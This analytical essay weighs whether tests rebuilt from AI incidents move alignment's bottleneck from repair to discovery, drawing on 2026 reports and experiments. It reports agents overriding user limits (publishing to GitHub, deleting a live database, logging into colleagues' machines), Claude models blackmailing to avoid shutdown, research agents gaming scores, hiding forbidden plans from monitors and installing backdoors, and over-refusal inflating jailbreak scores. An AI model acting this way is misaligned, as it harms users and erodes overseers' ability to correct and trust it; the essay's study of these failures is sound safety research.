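# Whether incident-derived tests move the alignment bottleneck from iteration to discovery

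## What is an incident-derived test, and what is claimed for it?

An *alignment failure* is behaviour by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user authorised or would have wanted. An *incident* is a particular occasion when this happens in real use, including use by the developer's own staff. An *incident-derived test* recreates an incident so that the developer can test later versions of the system on it. The test runs offline, without real users or live systems, so a failed run harms nobody and the developer can repeat it as often as the computing budget allows. One view in AI safety holds that such tests make repair fast, and that the slow part of the work is now finding failures that nobody has thought to test for.

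*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how OpenAI went through this process with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access and saw behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. When earlier models met a restriction in their working environment, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying. On one task it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because the benchmark's rules asked entrants to do so. On another task it tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately.

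OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. It had also noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and that can stop the session and alert the user. Before restoring staff access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. The post has no dates for the pause or the stages of the repair, and a claim about bottlenecks depends on how long each stage takes.

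### From the incident to the test

An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Giving an agent the same task again rarely shows whether a repair has worked, according to *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026). The model's answers vary from run to run even with its randomness setting at zero, the files and databases it reads have changed since the first run, and retries alter the number of steps in a session. Chawla and Koul's software therefore records the inputs and outputs whenever the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later replay part of the session from this record and run new code at a chosen point. In one of their examples, a trading agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, on a request for about $1,000. The replay feeds that recorded order to a revised trading tool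 and checks that the tool blocks it. A team can use this check as a *regression test*, which is rerun on every new version to see whether a known failure has come back.

Chawla and Koul's evidence is thin, consisting of six short incidents they wrote themselves, with a simple stand-in for the model. But it does show a limit of any test made from a single recording. They planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools, and no test built from those recordings could have caught 110 of them, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or gave the same result with or without the fault.

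A replay of this sort mostly checks the software around the model. When the fix is to retrain the model, the test has to put the model back in the situation and let it decide again. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) built such tests from public reports. In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission.

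Wang and colleagues began with published incident reports, which they checked against the most detailed sources open to outsiders. Of the 253 incident records they collected, 76 needed correcting and 2 conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline attributed a deletion to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed it to human error. They then reconstructed the setting of the Replit case offline: a code repository with a bug to fix, a freeze in force, and software checks that shared the live database and could wipe it when run. They counted a session as a failure if the database lost rows. A program grades each session by inspecting the database afterwards. It does not use the agent's own account, because agents misreport what they have done, as Replit's did. Finally, they ran current models through the scenario repeatedly.

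A model might also lose data for reasons that have nothing to do with the reported cause, so each test has a control from which only the hazard is missing. In the Replit control, the software checks use a temporary database. What Wang and colleagues estimate, for a model M, is a difference between two probabilities:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard, and do(·) means that the experimenter added or removed the hazard. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The difference is therefore about one half, which supports the reported cause.

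Wang and colleagues set conditions to keep a rebuilt scene from misleading. The harm must be possible when the hazard is present and impossible in the control, and the two versions must differ only in the hazard. An agent doing the task in an ordinary way must encounter the hazard. The builders may not add any rule, pressure or hint that is not in the incident report, because added pressure would make it a different test.

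AI agents did most of the work of building 108 tests from 96 incidents, at $3.28 a test, and 89% of the tests reproduced the reported harm. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. In a test based on an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals, the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions. Running the tests on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47.

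Repeating a test matters more here than for ordinary software. If a model causes no harm in 15 sessions, its true failure rate may still be as high as about 20%, by the 95% bound that Wang and colleagues use, and 30 harmless sessions lower the bound only to about 11%. OpenAI had the logs of its own incidents, but it notes that its replays will not always lead the model into the same misbehaviour, because of chance and imperfections in the rebuilt environments.

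Incidents can also help test designers find failures they had not looked for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue with 336 public records in its main set, compares its records with InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to come across. The comparison showed that tests built only around attacks leave out failures that involve no adversary. Such failures are common in the public record. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. However, this kind of catalogue cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because it contains only the incidents that somebody chose to disclose.

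### The argument for discovery as the bottleneck

*Iteration* is the loop in which someone proposes a fix, trains the model, scores it on a test and tries again. *Discovery* is noticing and recognising a kind of failure for which no test yet exists. The claim made for incident-derived tests is that they move the *bottleneck*, the step whose speed limits the speed of the whole process, from iteration to discovery. It rests on five premises:

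1. Repair used to be slow because each attempt needed people to run and judge it, or a deployment to show whether it had worked.
2. An offline test removes that need.
3. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and score experiments meant to make a model better aligned, can exploit such a test quickly.
4. No test exists for a failure that nobody has seen.
5. Unseen failures come to light mainly in use.

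If all of this is right, repair speeds up, discovery does not, and discovery sets the pace.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports the premises about repair. They write that human researcher time still limits progress on known failures because each round of repair is slow. Someone has to think of a method, test it, and check that the repair carries over to new situations without harming the model's general abilities. In their August 2026 experiment, AI agents did most of this work for ten kinds of failure, all of which already had public benchmarks. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. For these, Chen and colleagues say, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", meaning they have no score to raise through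 repeated search.

OpenAI's July post addresses both halves of the claim. On repair, OpenAI reports that improving on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. The post gives no figures to support this, such as failure rates from before and after or the number of tests. OpenAI also changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period, so even a steep fall in failures would not show how much of it came from training against the tests. On discovery, OpenAI writes that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". That is hard to dispute, but it is too weak to establish the claim, since a suite that misses some failures may still catch most of them before release.

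In another incident, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes an evaluation the company then built to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure in that setting. Running the model with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, without retraining it, could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The reduction was measured in the evaluation, not in later use. OpenAI adds that future incidents may not resemble this one, so its priority is to develop general techniques that also work against unforeseen kinds of misalignment.

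Even if all five premises are true, the argument has a gap, because none of them specifies how long any step takes. A failure that appears only in use may still appear within a day if enough people are using the model, which would make discovery quick. The conclusion follows only if waiting for failures to appear and recognising them takes longer than building the tests and fixing what they catch. The argument also assumes that a model that passes the test has stopped misbehaving in use.

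### Where else the limit could lie

Some critics would say that the bottleneck has always been fixing failures rather than finding them. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and disclosing the problem. He argued, though, that the July measures improved the safeguards without addressing the cause of the behaviour, which he attributes to the training process, and that nobody knows how to fix that process. This is a little hard on OpenAI, which did retrain the model to retain its instructions, as Mowshowitz mentions, though it is unclear whether that training addressed the cause. If he is right, a model could pass every test drawn from the July failures and still find a new way round the next restriction, and discovering failures sooner would mostly add to the number that nobody can fix.

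If the bottleneck has moved to discovery, known failures should disappear soon after someone writes a test for them and not return in later versions. Most of the time taken to deal with a failure would be *detection lag*, the time between its first occurrence and the developer recognising it.

The five premises assume that turning a recognised failure into a trustworthy test costs nothing. At $3.28 a test, that is nearly true, at least where a program can check for the harm, such as missing rows in a database. Some of the July failures were harder to check for, because each step could look acceptable on its own and only the sequence was objectionable. OpenAI says that a useful evaluation should reflect the range and length of sessions in real deployment, and a test of something that happens only after days of work may take days to run. Chen and colleagues expect that observing such failures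 reliably will take many long runs, which would also slow iteration. People still do the vetting, too. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 of a benchmark's examples and 25 model responses by hand before admitting it to their experiment. If building valid tests is the bottleneck, developers will have logs of many failures that they recognise but cannot yet score.

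## How fast can automated researchers fix a failure that has a test?

Given good tests and a small model, AI agents can find a training method that clearly reduces a known failure within a day or two. This is the main result of an August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the most direct evidence so far on how fast known failures can be fixed. Most of the ten failures in the experiment had several public benchmarks, but a developer who has just discovered a failure in deployment has much less to test against.

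### One run of the experiment

Each run dealt with one failure in one openly available model. The models were small by current standards, with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

At the start of a run, four agents search the web for earlier work on the failure and write a shared survey that describes each method in enough detail to reproduce it. Five more agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel to fix the model. Their briefing defines the failure, lists the benchmarks used for scoring and gives the model's current result on each, but it includes no benchmark questions.

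From then on, each agent repeats the same cycle. It reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and writes a short paper describing it before testing, so that it can't fit the explanation to the results. A monitor, also running on Claude, reads the code and rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model, because copying a better-behaved model would show little about the method. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 data-centre graphics processor (GPU). A separate evaluator scores the trained model and returns only totals. The result and the code go on a shared leaderboard so the other agents can build on them. The run stops after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores level off. Most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods.

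The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method has covered. For each benchmark b, where a perfect score is 1:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Suppose a model scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20 on three benchmarks before training and 0.75, 0.70 and 0.84 after it. Training has closed 0.50, 0.25 and 0.80 of the gap between each starting score and a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the cube root of 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.80, or about 46%. An ordinary average would give 52%. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.20, the ordinary average would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent cannot get far by working on the easiest benchmark and neglecting the others.

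The evaluator also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and disqualified a method if any of the three results fell significantly.

### What the agents achieved

The agents raised the score on all ten failures, though by very different amounts. The last column shows how long the team took, from its first idea, to beat the best human proposal. Nobody submitted a proposal for three of the failures.

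| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Hours to pass best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
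| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | – |
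| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 7.4 |

A method can raise scores like these by fitting the benchmarks, with little change in the underlying behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore kept back a *held-out test* for each failure, hidden from the researcher during the repair. For prompt injection, this was InjecAgent, the only benchmark for that failure in which the model has to use software tools. The leading method beat the original model on all ten held-out tests. For each failure, the team then took the leading method with the best held-out result and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement carried over.

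They also ran Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One AI model generates a new scenario and runs a conversation of one, three or five turns with the model under test, and a judge rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length.

For comparison, 28 human researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each proposal. They averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents found something better than the proposals on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Excluding GPUs, five agents cost about $128 for 6.4 hours and at most $960 for a full 48-hour run,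 compared with $1,200 for one eight-hour proposal.

A quarter of the way through, the average score across the ten runs had already reached about 80% of its final value. 30 runs that began from a human researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

Larger models took far more computing. In two further runs, 12 agents worked for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each run used about 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with at most 240 for five agents with one GPU each over 48 hours. The average audit rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. The agents made much bigger gains only with models that also refused more harmless requests, which the team had ruled out in advance. On the 32-billion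 model, the best attempt that passed all the checks scored 22 out of 100 on a combined scale, and the best rejected attempt scored 48.

### Using a current model to repair its successor

In all of these runs, a strong model repaired weaker ones. A developer that wants its current model to help align the next one needs a weaker model to repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had been through some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does. Sonnet 5 scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on a general capability index, at 156 against 158.

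Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. The team scored each attempt with Petri on all ten failures together. They rejected any attempt that made one failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to recognise a test. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

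That is a striking result for two and a half days of work, but it does not yet show that an agent can replace a developer's alignment training. The 65% comes from the same audit that the agent was optimising against, and production training has to address much that this audit leaves out, such as political bias, an example Anthropic gives in its summary of the study.

### How far to trust the figures

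The comparison with humans shows very little about relative speed. The human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a score, so they could not correct a bad setting or abandon a failing idea. The agents tried around 150 methods and saw a score after each one they trained. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not treat the comparison as direct. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which is why the agents could beat the humans on reward hacking immediately. On the other four failures, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat them.

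Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over humans look larger than it was. On deception, it compares 85% of the gap closed by the agents with 20% closed by the humans. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all the human ideas. When Anthropic compares the agents' best method with the best human proposal, the agents' lead on deception is 20%.

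Choosing the best of about 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' results. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 150 equally good methods each took such a test once, the top score would, on average, be about nine points too high. The methods were not equally good, so the real bias is probably smaller, and the held-out tests and audits show that the improvement was not all luck. But the last gains on the leaderboard may make little practical difference. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered the audit rating from 7.5 to 5.4, while the winner lowered it only to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middling method lowered it from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. The team audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so this is weak evidence, but it would mean that useful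 repair takes even less time than the full runs suggest.

The capability check was rather loose because, with only 200 questions, it could detect only losses above roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following passed the check despite falling on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop on its own might be noise, but if training had no effect, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several runs started from the same model. Mathematics also fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run, which had the best score in the table. A developer could not ship a model with losses like these without more work, which the 48 hours do not include.

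Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating by having a monitor read the record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fit more than one category). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% figure is a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some cases. The agents did not try very hard to hide their cheating, and a more determined agent might leave less evidence in its reasoning.

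### One benchmark is not enough

The study's most important result for incident-derived tests comes from an experiment in its appendix, in which Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for each failure. The August runs used three to five, but a typical incident in Wang and colleagues' collection yielded about one test.

A team of agents working against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method generalized poorly to two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents never saw. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one and −11.9% on the other, where it left the model worse than before.

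The researchers repeated the exercise on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark, trained and scored 453 methods in total. On the teams' own benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on the three measures the team had not seen, one of which checked whether the model still answered harmless questions. But on average, these scores hardly differed from the original model's.

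Making a model refuse more requests is also an easy way to raise its score when there is only one benchmark. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal scored far higher than the ones they accepted (80% against 29% on one, and 95% against 43% on the other). In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A team that trained against one incident-derived test, without checking ordinary helpfulness, could easily mistake such a model for a success.

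A single incident may still be enough for a repair. For deception, the agents worked against three parts of one benchmark, which cover different ways of getting a model to state a falsehood, and the result carried over to a separate held-out benchmark. So the tests may not need to come from independent sources if they put the model in different enough situations. A developer could write several versions of one incident, varying the tools, the restrictions and the reasons for breaking them. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system to turn a few recorded examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation. Until someone tries this, it is hard to say how many versions would be enough.

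### Agents on less convenient problems

An earlier Anthropic study gives a better comparison with human researchers, but its agents' methods generalised less well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. It stands in for the problem people may later face of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the weak model judged which of two chat replies was better, and the strong model had to learn from those judgements, including the mistaken ones. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

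Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Unlike the August participants, these researchers could see their results and try again. However, they were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task but only 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tried only one idea. The August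 trial on the Opus checkpoint avoided this difficulty because the agent searched on the model it was meant to improve. Searching this way may well be safer for a developer, even though each attempt costs more.

The agents in this study also cheated in ways the team had not predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and stopped using the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. After the team patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving to designing evaluations that agents can optimise against without overfitting.

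Arcadia Impact, which has a team working on automated alignment research, met the same problem in less controlled conditions. Its post *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. In the first run, the agents had to teach a model invented associations, such as red with dog and triangle, without damaging its coherence. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then questioned copies of the agents and learned that one agent had begun to optimise directly against the hidden test, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit noise in the scoring.

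None of this spoiled the result, but a researcher who knew the task well had missed it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which would make such oversights more likely. They are mainly concerned with research that is hard to grade, and Chen and colleagues chose benchmarked failures partly to avoid that problem.

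In the second Arcadia run, the agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so they made up harder tests and then found a method that worked. Arcadia's researchers call this by far their most successful run, and think it went well because the agents had no score left to improve. A repeat of the task went much the same way.

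In the third run, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have absorbed Claude's opinions, and AI judges graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed. The agents had discovered that the judges might give the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 the next, so they kept resubmitting it. When the researchers asked for something new, the agents made a slightly larger edit, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. The assignment fixed the conclusion before anyone had looked at the evidence, which the researchers think may have encouraged the gaming. But a reader commented that Claude had done the same on an ordinary image-processing task, even after the reader told it that only a separate, hidden test counted.

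How much of this would carry over to repairing real incidents probably depends on the test. A check for missing database rows, like the one for the Replit incident, gives an agent little noise to exploit. Some of OpenAI's July failures require a judge to assess a whole session, which is closer to the conditions of Arcadia's third run.

### What the agents had before they started

The 6.4 hours start at the agents' first idea, after people had already done much of the work. Someone had named each failure and defined it as a specific behaviour. For each benchmark, the briefing included a line on what would improve its score. Chen and colleagues had checked by hand that each benchmark had correct answers, added something to the others, and brought out the failure rather than confusion about the task. Each benchmark also had to run in about 30 minutes. A test for a failure that appears only after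 days of work could not run that quickly, which is one reason they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

The team also chose models that showed each failure clearly and had plenty of room to improve. The agents could also draw on published methods, which wouldn't exist for a failure discovered last week. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single sycophancy trial without the survey of earlier work, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, but results vary so much from run to run that the difference could be chance.

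The paper's new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already understand well. Agents can do part of the preparation, as they did for Wang and colleagues, but perhaps not the most important part. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how people direct research agents in creating benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. In OpenAI's case, someone had to notice the behaviour and decide what a test of it should measure before an agent could have started on a repair.

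## Does passing the test mean the failure is fixed?

A better score on an incident-derived test does not show what the model has learned. OpenAI's long-horizon model published its results on GitHub despite an instruction to post them only to Slack. Suppose OpenAI trains it until it passes every replay of that task. The model may have learned only to stay off GitHub in this kind of task. It may have learned to respect its users' limits generally, which is what OpenAI wants. Or it may respect them only when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

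The score would be the same in each case, but the model would behave differently elsewhere:

| What the model has learned | Close variants of the incident | Unfamiliar situations that invite the same fault | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid the tested cases | Behaves well | Misbehaves | Misbehaves, except in similar cases |
| To avoid the whole class of failure | Behaves well | Behaves well | Behaves well |
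| To behave well in tests | Behaves well | Behaves well if it recognises the test | Misbehaves |

Tests in unfamiliar situations will expose a narrow fix, and they need not take much more effort than the original test. It is harder to tell whether a model has really been fixed or only behaves well in tests, because the best evidence comes from real use and accumulates slowly. If a fault occurs in one session in 1,000, a developer has to check about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

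### Training on the test and training on the reasons

Anthropic's work on blackmail is the clearest evidence on the difference between narrow and broad repairs. In Anthropic's fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. Anthropic used three *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The model could blackmail someone in the first, sabotage research in the second, and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

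The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of that data. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

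Training worked better with conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations reduced the honeypot rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also misbehaved least overall in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

The advice format did not achieve this by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the failure rate was 19%, not far below the original 22%. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution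 documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

These results are a problem for automated repair. An agent that saw only the honeypot score would get about the same result from the large set of test-like scenarios as from the advice, so only the cost of the data would give it a reason to choose the method that carries over beyond the test. The team could see the difference because it had other measurements. It had also looked for a cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour was on chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. One sign of this was that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

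Anthropic has also seen the difference in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and that model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from the training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic did not train on those scenarios. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

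Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. They object to using it for blackmail because they regard blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. After a new incident, a developer has to decide whether the problem is narrow or broad, often from a single example.

### How often broad repairs work

Broad repairs are possible, then, but they do not seem reliable yet. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from inside Anthropic, seven months after the company published its success in reducing blackmail.

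In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately removed the models' usual cyber safeguards. But Anthropic had described both faults before the incidents, in the reports it publishes with new models, and had not managed to remove them. This also counts against the idea that discovery is now the main obstacle.

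Other attempts at broad repair have had mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained with documents about aligned AI did about as well on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained with documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI's documents and model differed from Anthropic's, so this result and Anthropic's can both be right. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated another OpenAI experiment, which rewarded broad traits such as truthfulness. They got similar improvements with one open model and much weaker ones with others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

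A repair may also depend on what the model learned earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that models first given different documents about how they should behave can learn different values from identical alignment training. So a developer who reuses last year's repair data on a new model can't assume it will have the same effect, and has to run the broader tests again.

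*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents a simple economic model of the problem. A trainer chooses some situations and prescribes what the agent should do in them. The agent always obeys there, but everywhere else it follows its own bias, which the training may have shifted. A test made up of the trained situations will therefore show perfect behaviour whether or not the bias has changed.

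In this model, the best training overcorrects. To repair an agent that oversteps its limits, the trainer would teach it to be more cautious in the chosen situations than anyone wants it to be there, so that it behaves better in the rest. An overcorrected agent would lose points on a test that requires exactly the right behaviour in the trained situations, so choosing the training with the best score could mean rejecting the training that helps most elsewhere. In the model's pessimistic case, the agent's bias can take any form, so the trainer gains nothing by planning for generalisation and may as well choose each training situation only for the value of correcting behaviour in that situation.

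How wide a class of failures to test is partly a matter of judgement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail research and found four more failures in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Someone who defines the original failure as blackmail would call these new discoveries, but under a broader definition, such as taking drastic or dishonest action for a goal, some of them might be evidence that the first repair was too narrow.

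### OpenAI's retest and the case for a coverage map

OpenAI's July retest replayed the old situations to evaluate its new monitoring system, not to show whether the model itself had improved. The model still misbehaved in some of them, and the safeguards missed some of its actions. In one, it tried to log in to machines belonging to other OpenAI employees without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI's low severity rating seems fair for the damage but rather generous for what the model attempted.

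Yoav Hollander criticised the retest in a 2026 post for Foretellix, a company that works on verifying self-driving vehicles. He helped invent coverage-driven verification, a method for testing computer chips that vehicle developers also use. He mainly objects that the replays are tied to incidents OpenAI already knew about. The replays vary a little by chance, but none moves far from the original situation.

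He also asked why the existing tests had missed the GitHub failure when OpenAI already had a rule against it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes a chain of command for deciding which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Under it, the instruction to use only Slack should have outranked the benchmark's rules. A model should also ask before taking a costly or irreversible action if the instructions are unclear, according to the Spec.

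OpenAI publishes tests for the Model Spec, labelled by clause. Hollander counted 47 test prompts for the general chain-of-command clause. He found none for the clause that applied here, which covers users who implicitly give authority to text the model receives through its tools. He also found none for the clauses on side effects or on confirming irreversible actions. The public tests therefore covered the easy applications of the rule but not the hard one. OpenAI says it measures the behaviour of agents with internal tests, which Hollander could not count, so the real gap may be smaller.

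His remedy is a *coverage map*. The developer lists the features of a situation that might affect the model's behaviour, divides each into a few values, and tests the combinations. A small map for the GitHub failure could use three features: who gave the conflicting instruction, whether the action is reversible, and how far into the task the conflict arises. In every scenario, the user has set a limit and a later instruction conflicts with it. The table has an example for each combination of the first two features.

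| Source of the conflicting instruction | Action is easy to undo | Action is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a later message | The user asks for a fix that involves a file the agent was to leave alone | The user asks the agent to "finish up with the client" after telling it to send nothing |
| Materials the user told the agent to follow | A project guide calls for a draft in a shared folder | A release guide ends with the command to publish |
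| Text the agent happens to come across | A comment in a file calls for switching off a check | A web page asks for the file by email |

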